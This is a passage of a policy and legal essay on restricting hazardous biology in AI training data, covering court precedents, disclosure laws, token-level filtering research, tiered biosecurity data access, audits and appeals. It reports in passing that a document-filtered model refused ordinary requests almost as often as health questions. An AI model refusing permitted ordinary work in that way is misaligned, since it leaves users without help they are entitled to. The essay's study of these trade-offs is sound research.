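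Warren relied heavily on the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts "all data" on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons unless the government has declassified it. He called that law the most vital difference from the 1971 Pentagon Papers case, in which the Supreme Court let newspapers publish a secret history of the Vietnam War. No equivalent law makes biological information secret from the moment someone thinks of it. The Federation of American Scientists told Warren that genetic engineering might one day produce knowledge that should not be published, while also raising questions the public needed to discuss. It urged the two sides to settle out of court.

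The Progressive asked Judge Warren to reconsider because the three key concepts in its article had by then become public elsewhere. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, and the magazine ran the article in November 1979. No higher court ruled on Warren's reasoning, which makes it a weak precedent.

The hypothetical statute may not be a prior restraint, since the authors have already published and the developer would be punished only after breaking the law. It would look much more like one if an agency had to approve each training corpus in advance. Mark and Scher explain that such a scheme would need clear standards, prompt decisions and a right to go to court, and that the government would bear the burden of justifying a refusal.

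### What users could claim

The doctor with the transplant patient might have her own claim. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made Americans return a postcard before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), it held that the state couldn't punish a man for having obscene films at home, and said the Constitution protects the right to receive information and ideas. Barthold thinks this right is the strongest argument for protecting AI output, because it doesn't depend on whether a model or a company is a speaker.

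*Lamont* is encouraging for the doctor because the Court struck down the law even though readers only had to return a card to get their mail. She can likewise find the missing papers in a library, but she may not know to look for them.

Her claim has limits. *Lamont* concerned particular publications that somebody had already sent, while she wants a company to be free to build a better tool. Barthold himself concedes that *Stanley* is partly about privacy in the home. A court that followed Salib would treat the statute as a burden on a tool for learning and might apply a less strict test. She could assert this right only against the government, not against a developer that chose to filter the papers.

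### Pressure without a statute

Officials can also get material removed without passing a law. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association claimed that New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, had offered to be lenient about an insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that, if this was true, she had violated the First Amendment. Officials may criticize speech and try to persuade companies to stop carrying it, but they may not use threats to suppress it. A health secretary could therefore ask OpenAI to remove virology from its training data, but a regulator who hinted at an investigation if the company refused would probably be breaking the law.

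It can be hard to prove that government pressure caused a company to remove speech. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users sued, claiming that federal officials had pressed companies to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. The Supreme Court rejected the suit without deciding whether the officials had gone too far, because the plaintiffs couldn't show that the government had caused their past harms or was likely to cause more. The companies had their own reasons for removing such posts and had started doing so before much of the pressure.

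A scientist who suspected government pressure on a training-data filter would find it even harder to prove than the *Murthy* plaintiffs did, because they knew which posts had disappeared. She would have to discover that a paper was missing from the training data, and then show that the company, which may have been filtering biology for years, wouldn't have removed it anyway. The company could sue more easily, but it might prefer to stay on good terms with its regulators. Even a strong case may bring no compensation. In 2025 an appeals court held that Vullo was immune from the NRA's claim because the law hadn't been clear enough when she acted.

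Governments have more freedom to set requirements when they are customers, and Barthold thinks the order on "woke AI" may be constitutional because it covers only the models that federal agencies use.

Lawsuits for damages can push developers in the same direction. The Free Speech Center's *How Does the First Amendment Govern Liability for AI* explains that the Supreme Court treats a state court's award of damages for speech as an act of the state, because fear of a ruinous award can silence people as effectively as a fine. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* describes a pending case over a mass shooting at Florida State University. The widow of one victim says that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack and that the First Amendment doesn't protect OpenAI. If courts began to award large sums in such cases, developers might filter out dangerous subjects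 on their lawyers' advice, even without a government order.

### Requiring disclosure instead

A law that made developers say what they had removed would burden speech differently, by compelling it. xAI, the maker of Grok, is making this objection to California's AB 2013, which requires developers to summarize their training data. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) reports that Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law in March 2026 but saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win. The appeal was still pending in June.

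Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech, because they help people compare products, and applied intermediate scrutiny. Courts have been stricter with laws that make companies give opinions on disputed subjects. Sokhansanj and Arnold therefore advise legislators to ask for facts rather than judgments. Legislators would follow that advice fairly well if they required companies to publish the share of virology papers removed, but not if they required companies to say whether the removals had harmed science.

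### Europe and international law

European courts would focus less on whether training is speech than on whether the restriction is proportionate. Article 11 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the freedom to receive and impart information without interference by public authority, and Article 13 states that scientific research "shall be free of constraint". Article 52 allows limits on both rights if they have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right, and are necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim. The Charter binds EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law, so it mostly doesn't cover a developer's voluntary filter, just as the First Amendment mostly doesn't in the United States.

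The closest European precedent concerns copyright. Poland challenged an EU rule that in practice makes large video sites scan uploads for pirated material. In *Poland v Parliament and Council* (2022), the EU's Court of Justice upheld the rule because it came with safeguards, including a way for users to complain, but warned that a filter that couldn't adequately tell lawful from unlawful material would violate Article 11. Hazard filters are meant to remove certain lawful papers, and they often remove related ones by mistake, so an EU law requiring them would need a strong justification and probably some means of correcting errors. The comparison is inexact because an upload filter stops a person from publishing and a training-data filter doesn't.

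The EU hasn't passed such a law. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how they can show that they comply. The risks it says developers must consider include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. Its examples of safety measures include filtering training data, monitoring conversations, training models to refuse and releasing them in stages. A developer may choose other measures if they are good enough.

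The code may still favour filtering in practice. It calls for safeguards that can withstand jailbreaks and hostile fine-tuning and that suit how the developer releases the model. A company that publishes its weights has few other ways to meet that standard. The code doesn't require developers to measure how much legitimate science a filter removes, so a filter that needlessly removes a lot of it could still comply.

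International law protects science more directly than the American Constitution does. Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights recognizes everyone's right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress, and commits governments to respect the freedom that research needs. The UN committee that monitors the treaty said in 2020 that these benefits include scientific knowledge itself, not only medicines and machines. The committee accepts limits that are lawful, necessary and proportionate, and expects governments to choose the least restrictive measure that works.

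A scientist could use Article 15 to argue against a broad filtering law, but she would struggle to enforce the article. The United States signed the covenant in 1977 but never ratified it. Even in countries that ratified it, no court seems to have decided whether the right to science includes access to an AI model that has learned virology. A government could use the same article to defend a careful filter, since people can't enjoy the benefits of science if someone uses it to start an epidemic.

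A government could also cite the Biological Weapons Convention for or against a filtering law. Article IV obliges members to prevent anyone on their territory from developing biological weapons, and Article X commits them to the fullest possible exchange of scientific information for peaceful purposes, though neither article mentions training data.

### What the law requires now

No American statute in force is known to require developers to filter out hazardous content. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish safety frameworks but let them choose their own safeguards. China's binding rules require developers to filter out political and other prohibited content, but its guidance on weapons data is voluntary.

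Pending bills are harder to be sure about, because American legislatures consider so many. The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, which members of both parties introduced in the House of Representatives in 2026, concerns disclosure. Other proposals would create a "duty of care", requiring AI companies to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. Barthold mentions a draft federal bill and one in Illinois, and objects that when a product consists of speech, a duty of care is a duty to censor. His objection is overstated for weapons knowledge, since a company could meet the duty by blocking a few dangerous conversations. But a developer of open-weight models can't block conversations, and its lawyers might well decide that removing most of virology from its models is the safest way to show that it took care.

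## Proposals for narrower and more accountable restrictions

A developer that fears a lawsuit could delete dangerous passages and keep the text around them, rather than removing most of virology or none of it. Governments could also restrict a small amount of new data before anyone trains a model on it. Neither change would make a developer correct its mistakes, so critics also need procedures such as audits and appeals.

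### Removing passages instead of documents

The filters that EleutherAI and Anthropic tested delete a whole document even if only one paragraph is hazardous. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford tried removing individual tokens. They couldn't afford to train models large enough to have dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in. They wanted to remove medical knowledge and keep related subjects, especially biology.

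To get examples of medical tokens, the researchers ran sample documents through an existing model, Gemma 2, and used a tool called a sparse autoencoder to break its internal activity into features, many of which correspond to a recognizable topic. They found 600 features related to medicine and counted a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two. Tokens next to a medical token also counted if they matched more weakly, so that the filter would catch all of "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter." Running this process over a whole corpus would have cost too much, so they trained a small classifier to imitate it. The classifier uses the words on both sides of a token, because "virus" can mean a disease or a computer program.

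They then compared two kinds of token filter. With masking, the model still receives medical tokens as context but never learns to predict them. Removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model doesn't receive the token at all.

Token filtering removed medical ability far more thoroughly than document filtering. A 1.8-billion-parameter model trained with token filtering predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. Token filtering slightly lowered biology scores and left scores in other subjects about the same. In tests on smaller models at many thresholds, it reduced biology ability less than document filtering did for the same loss of medical ability.

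Document filtering did more damage because it also deleted a lot of non-medical text. The document classifier flagged 18% of documents, but only about half of the tokens in them were medical. If those documents were of average length, the non-medical text in them made up about 9% of the corpus.

Token filtering addresses part of the complaint that filters remove too much. A token filter would probably have cut the mention of COVID-19 from the basketball page and kept the rest. It helps virologists less, because most of a virology paper is about the subject being filtered. They might even be worse off, since a token filter also removes virology passages from documents that a document filter would keep. Rathi and Radford themselves call filtering a blunt instrument and say it is hard to get right for dual-use information.

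The evidence on hidden gaps is mixed. One token-filtered model answered a question about how adults get botulism by citing bullying, peer pressure and social media. A larger model's mistakes would probably be less obvious, which might be worse for the user. However, token removal also made it easier to teach a model to refuse health questions. After the same refusal training, a token-filtered model refused about twice as many health questions as the unfiltered one, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

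A developer could use this training to make a model output a warning that it lacks specialist knowledge. The warning might have to be vague, because models trained with token filtering were poor at distinguishing infectious disease from neurology.

### Controlling new data at its source

Bloomfield and colleagues propose controlling the most dangerous new data before scientists post it, whereas filtering deals with material that is already public. They set out the idea in *Science* in February 2026 and in a longer companion paper. According to Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, a Lawfare podcast, the proposal grew out of a meeting for the 50th anniversary of the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists discussed the risks of genetic engineering.

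The proposal sorts data into five biosecurity data levels.

| Level | What the data could teach a model | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | None, apart from optional monitoring |
| 1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with download limits and records of use |
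| 2 | How viruses from families that could cause animal pandemics jump between species, survive outside a host or escape detection | Checks on the user's identity |
| 3 | How viruses from families likely to infect humans spread, cause illness or resist immunity, drugs and vaccines | Approval of the intended use, in a secure computing environment |
| 4 | What makes a potential pandemic virus spread more easily, cause worse illness or evade immunity better than natural strains | Advance screening, in a secure environment with stricter monitoring |

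The stricter levels focus on experiments that link a change in a virus to a change in its behaviour. Scientists who needed such data would send their code to a secure computer, and only results that had been checked could leave. England's OpenSAFELY system already lets researchers study health records in a similar way. A scientist could train a model on the secure computer but couldn't take its weights away if the training data was highly hazardous.

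Congress would create a Pathogen Data Board of experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics to write the rules. The scientist in charge of a project would classify its data before collecting any, and an institutional or regional committee would check the classification by a guaranteed deadline. The board would review the most worrying kinds of experiment itself. Scientists could appeal to an independent body. The rules would also cover privately funded work, unlike the federal funding policy that did not cover the horsepox experiment.

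Bloomfield and colleagues would keep most data open because open data speeds up research and lets other scientists check it. They also want narrow rules so that scientists spend less time arguing about what the rules cover. "Legitimate researchers should have access," Pannu told Axios, but she doesn't want people downloading the most sensitive data anonymously.

Evo 2's developers left out almost exactly the sequences that fall in level 1, the lightest of the restricted levels. They had a reason to be stricter, since nobody can monitor what people do with a downloaded model. Still, the comparison suggests there are many options between leaving a virus out of a model and giving everyone unrestricted access to data on it.

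The data levels would address the complaint about private judges better than any filter, because a public board would write the rules and scientists could challenge its decisions. They would also make gaps easier to find, since a scientist could learn that a dataset exists and apply for it. They would create the permanent system for selective sharing that nobody could set up during the bird flu dispute.

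But the proposal restricts open science more than filtering does, because levels 1 to 4 apply to people as well as models. A law that stopped scientists from posting their own results would also burden speech more directly than a law about training data would.

The levels may not match the danger well either. Bloomfield and colleagues admit that some models predict how well a virus will do from sequences alone. If models can learn enough from sequences, restricting the experimental data will achieve less. The rules also wouldn't cover data that is already public, so developers would still have to decide whether to train on it.

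A report from Harvard's Belfer Center (2026) supports setting access to data by risk level and warns that inconsistent rules could restrict harmless data while leaving dangerous data open. It recommends copying dbGaP, the NIH's database of human genetic and health information, where committees approve requests for sensitive data. Bloomfield and colleagues treat these committees partly as a warning. Decisions can take months, scientists have called some of them arbitrary, and appealing is difficult or impossible. A new system that copied dbGaP's levels of access could create the same problems for researchers.

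### The problem of outbreaks

Stephen Turner of the University of Virginia admires the proposal but asks how it would have worked in early 2020. In *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), he recalls that scientists shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on January 10. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how it entered human cells. Moderna and BioNTech were choosing vaccine designs before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March.

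The genome alone would probably have fallen in level 1. Turner thinks much of the later work could have fallen in levels 3 or 4, including experiments on how mutations in the spike protein affect how well it binds to human cells and escapes antibodies. Vaccine makers need these findings, but so would someone trying to make the virus more dangerous, so the case for restricting access is strongest when access is most valuable.

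Bloomfield and colleagues anticipated this and would lift restrictions on data about a pathogen that is causing a significant, ongoing outbreak. Turner argues that in January 2020 nobody knew how significant the outbreak was, and a panel might not yet have met. He wants exceptions that take effect quickly and don't depend on a committee's deliberations.

One solution would be to decide in advance that restrictions on a virus's data will lapse automatically when a health agency confirms that the virus is spreading between people. The board could then restore them for particular datasets. The risk is that nobody can recall data once it has spread, but wrongly releasing data on a virus that is already infecting people may do less harm than delaying a vaccine by a month.

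A training-data filter is less suited to an outbreak than the data levels are, because a board can open a database in a day, while a developer that had filtered out coronavirus data would have to retrain its model or rely on searches.

### Published rules and audits

Some of the procedures that Bloomfield and colleagues designed for new data would also suit filters. A developer could start by publishing its criteria, the subjects it removes, and its reasons. The criteria should be specific enough that two specialists applying them to the same paper would usually agree, so "hazardous biology" would be too vague.

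An outside auditor would have to examine deleted documents to check whether a filter follows its published criteria. A random sample is enough to estimate the error rate, even among tens of millions of pages. Suppose specialists read a sample of 400 deleted documents and find that 300 don't meet the criteria. The estimated share of mistaken deletions is then 75%, give or take about four percentage points. At ten minutes a document, the review would take about 67 hours of specialist time.

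Auditors should sample each scientific field separately, because an overall error rate could hide heavy losses in one branch of medicine. Two specialists should judge each document, and auditors should publish how often the specialists disagreed. Auditors could keep the documents confidential and publish only the figures, to avoid giving anyone a list of dangerous papers.

An audit that counted only mistaken deletions would give a perfect score to a developer who removed nothing, so auditors should also check what the filter kept. Checking kept documents is harder because hazardous ones are rare. If one kept document in 10,000 is hazardous, a random sample of 400 has a 96% chance of containing none. Auditors would do better to read documents that scored just below the filter's threshold for removal.

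Bloomfield and colleagues want the reviewer to be a neutral arbiter, neither hostile to scientists nor dominated by their funders. For a filter, this would rule out a review panel that the developer chose and could dismiss. A panel of only virologists would also be a problem, and critics of the 2012 meeting in Geneva raised a similar objection about influenza researchers.

### How an appeal could work

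Gene therapy that uses viral vectors is a good test case for an appeals procedure. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) describes a company that redesigned the coat of a harmless virus so that it delivered DNA to 94% of the neurons in the brains of mice. Such a virus might one day help treat Huntington's disease. Yet WMDP lists research on viral vectors among its hazardous areas, so a filter based on that benchmark could easily remove much of the field.

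Suppose a language model's developer has published criteria that cover only methods for making pathogens more dangerous. A society of gene therapists thinks the filter has gone further. An appeal could run like this:

1. The developer's published figures show that the filter removed 45% of gene-therapy papers but only 3% of papers on general genetics. Without these figures, the society might never notice.
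2. The society submits a list of papers and some questions that the model answers badly. Bad answers don't prove that the papers were missing, so the developer checks the list against its record of deletions.
3. An independent panel reads a random sample of the deleted papers and decides, within 60 days, whether they meet the published criteria.
4. If they don't, the developer has to correct the classifier. If they do, the society can argue that the criteria are too broad, and the panel has to weigh the danger against the medical benefit.
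5. The panel publishes its decision, so that other developers and other fields can use it.

Letting a society appeal avoids a weakness of the older procedures, which mainly protected authors. A hospital or patients' group could also appeal on behalf of people who use the research but do not write it.

The hard part comes after the society wins. The developer can't simply put the papers back into a finished model.

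The cheapest remedy is to correct the filter for the next model, but gene therapists would have to wait for that model. In the meantime, the developer could give the current model a searchable collection of the missing papers. This would help with questions that a single paper can answer, but less with finding connections between papers that the model is unlikely to look up together.

Further training on the missing papers is a fuller remedy. It worked for the protein models that Maiwald and colleagues retrained. In the 650-million-parameter model, performance on non-viral proteins fell by less than a tenth as much as performance on viral proteins improved. A large chatbot would cost far more to retrain than these models did. Its developer would also have to repeat the safety tests, because extra training can weaken refusals and the new papers might restore some knowledge that was rightly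 filtered out.

This remedy takes more training when the filter is more thorough. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, restoring medical ability took nearly nine times as much training text after token removal as after document filtering. That is good protection against an attacker, but it would also slow a developer trying to correct a mistake.

The developer of an open-weight model can release a corrected version, but can't update the copies that people have already downloaded. The corrected version is at least safe to release if the panel has found the missing papers harmless.

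Appeals would work best before training. Filtering takes little computing compared with training, so a developer could run the filter, publish the share it removed from each field and give scientists a month to object. Correcting the classifier at that stage would take little extra work. A company racing its competitors would not welcome the delay, which is a good reason to ask all of them to accept it.

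### Expiry dates

If each restriction in a filter expired unless renewed, the developer would have to explain, perhaps every two years, why each subject should still be filtered. The case for removing a paper weakens if its contents reach ordinary textbooks or a good vaccine becomes available.

The most direct answer to the fear that filters will spread to other subjects is to require a separate published justification for each filtered subject and to let each filter lapse unless it is renewed. A company then couldn't quietly add a subject and leave it there for good. These rules wouldn't stop a government determined to add a political subject, but they would create regular occasions for people to object.

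Automatic expiry works better for filters than for the data levels. The papers a filter removes are already public, so an accidental lapse adds only the risk from models that learn them. For level 4 data, regular review is safer than automatic expiry, because if a restriction lapsed when the board missed a deadline, anyone could copy data that had never been public.

### Objections that remain

Better procedures offer little to someone who thinks nobody should keep published science from a model. An appeals panel can correct mistakes in applying a rule, but this person objects to the rule itself. They might even prefer a clumsy private filter to a respected public board, because people would be less likely to accept the filter as normal.

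A board that began by restricting a few datasets might find it hard to keep its scope narrow, because there is already some pressure for wider controls. Bloomfield and colleagues want to restrict a narrow set of data, but the Belfer Center argues that stricter and more consistent controls need to replace today's norms of open access. It also reports that members of both chambers of Congress introduced legislation in June 2026 to designate biological data a strategic national resource.

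Kaelber, who works on AI and bioengineering, thinks stronger safeguards on chatbots probably won't prevent biological threats, and that people will still need laboratory supplies to make a virus. He would put most of the effort into preparing to fight pandemics of known viruses. If he is right, even a very precise and accountable chatbot filter may be of little use. His argument is weaker against the data levels, because he also thinks specialized tools already help moderately skilled people alter existing viruses.

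Cost is a problem for small developers. Auditing ten fields as described above, with two specialists reading each document, would take more than 1,300 hours. A large company could easily absorb this, but a university group might decide not to release its model. Small developers could share one audited filter, though any mistake in it would then affect all their models.

Secure computing environments cost much more. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay for one that small laboratories can use for a fee. Turner points out in *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) that career incentives are also an obstacle. University promotion committees have only recently learned to value open software, and he doubts that most would give similar credit for a tool with restricted access. Researchers would have to maintain the tool for years with little benefit to their careers.

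Foreign models limit what any national rule can achieve. An American audit requirement would not bind a Chinese developer, and an American scientist or an attacker could download that developer's model. Pacific Forum, a foreign-policy institute, recommends that the United States and China cooperate on shared norms for open biological models.

One advantage of controlling data at its source is that no developer in any country can train on a dataset it can't obtain. Moritz Hanke, a co-author of the proposal, makes this argument in *Experts warn open access bio-data could help AI design dangerous pathogens* (Iraola Iribarren, 2026). Because open-weight biological models come from all over the world, he considers limits on sensitive data one of the most promising ways to reduce the risk. But Bloomfield and colleagues concede that the system can last only if every country with major biology laboratories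 adopts similar rules. A laboratory in a country without them could repeat the experiments and post the results publicly.
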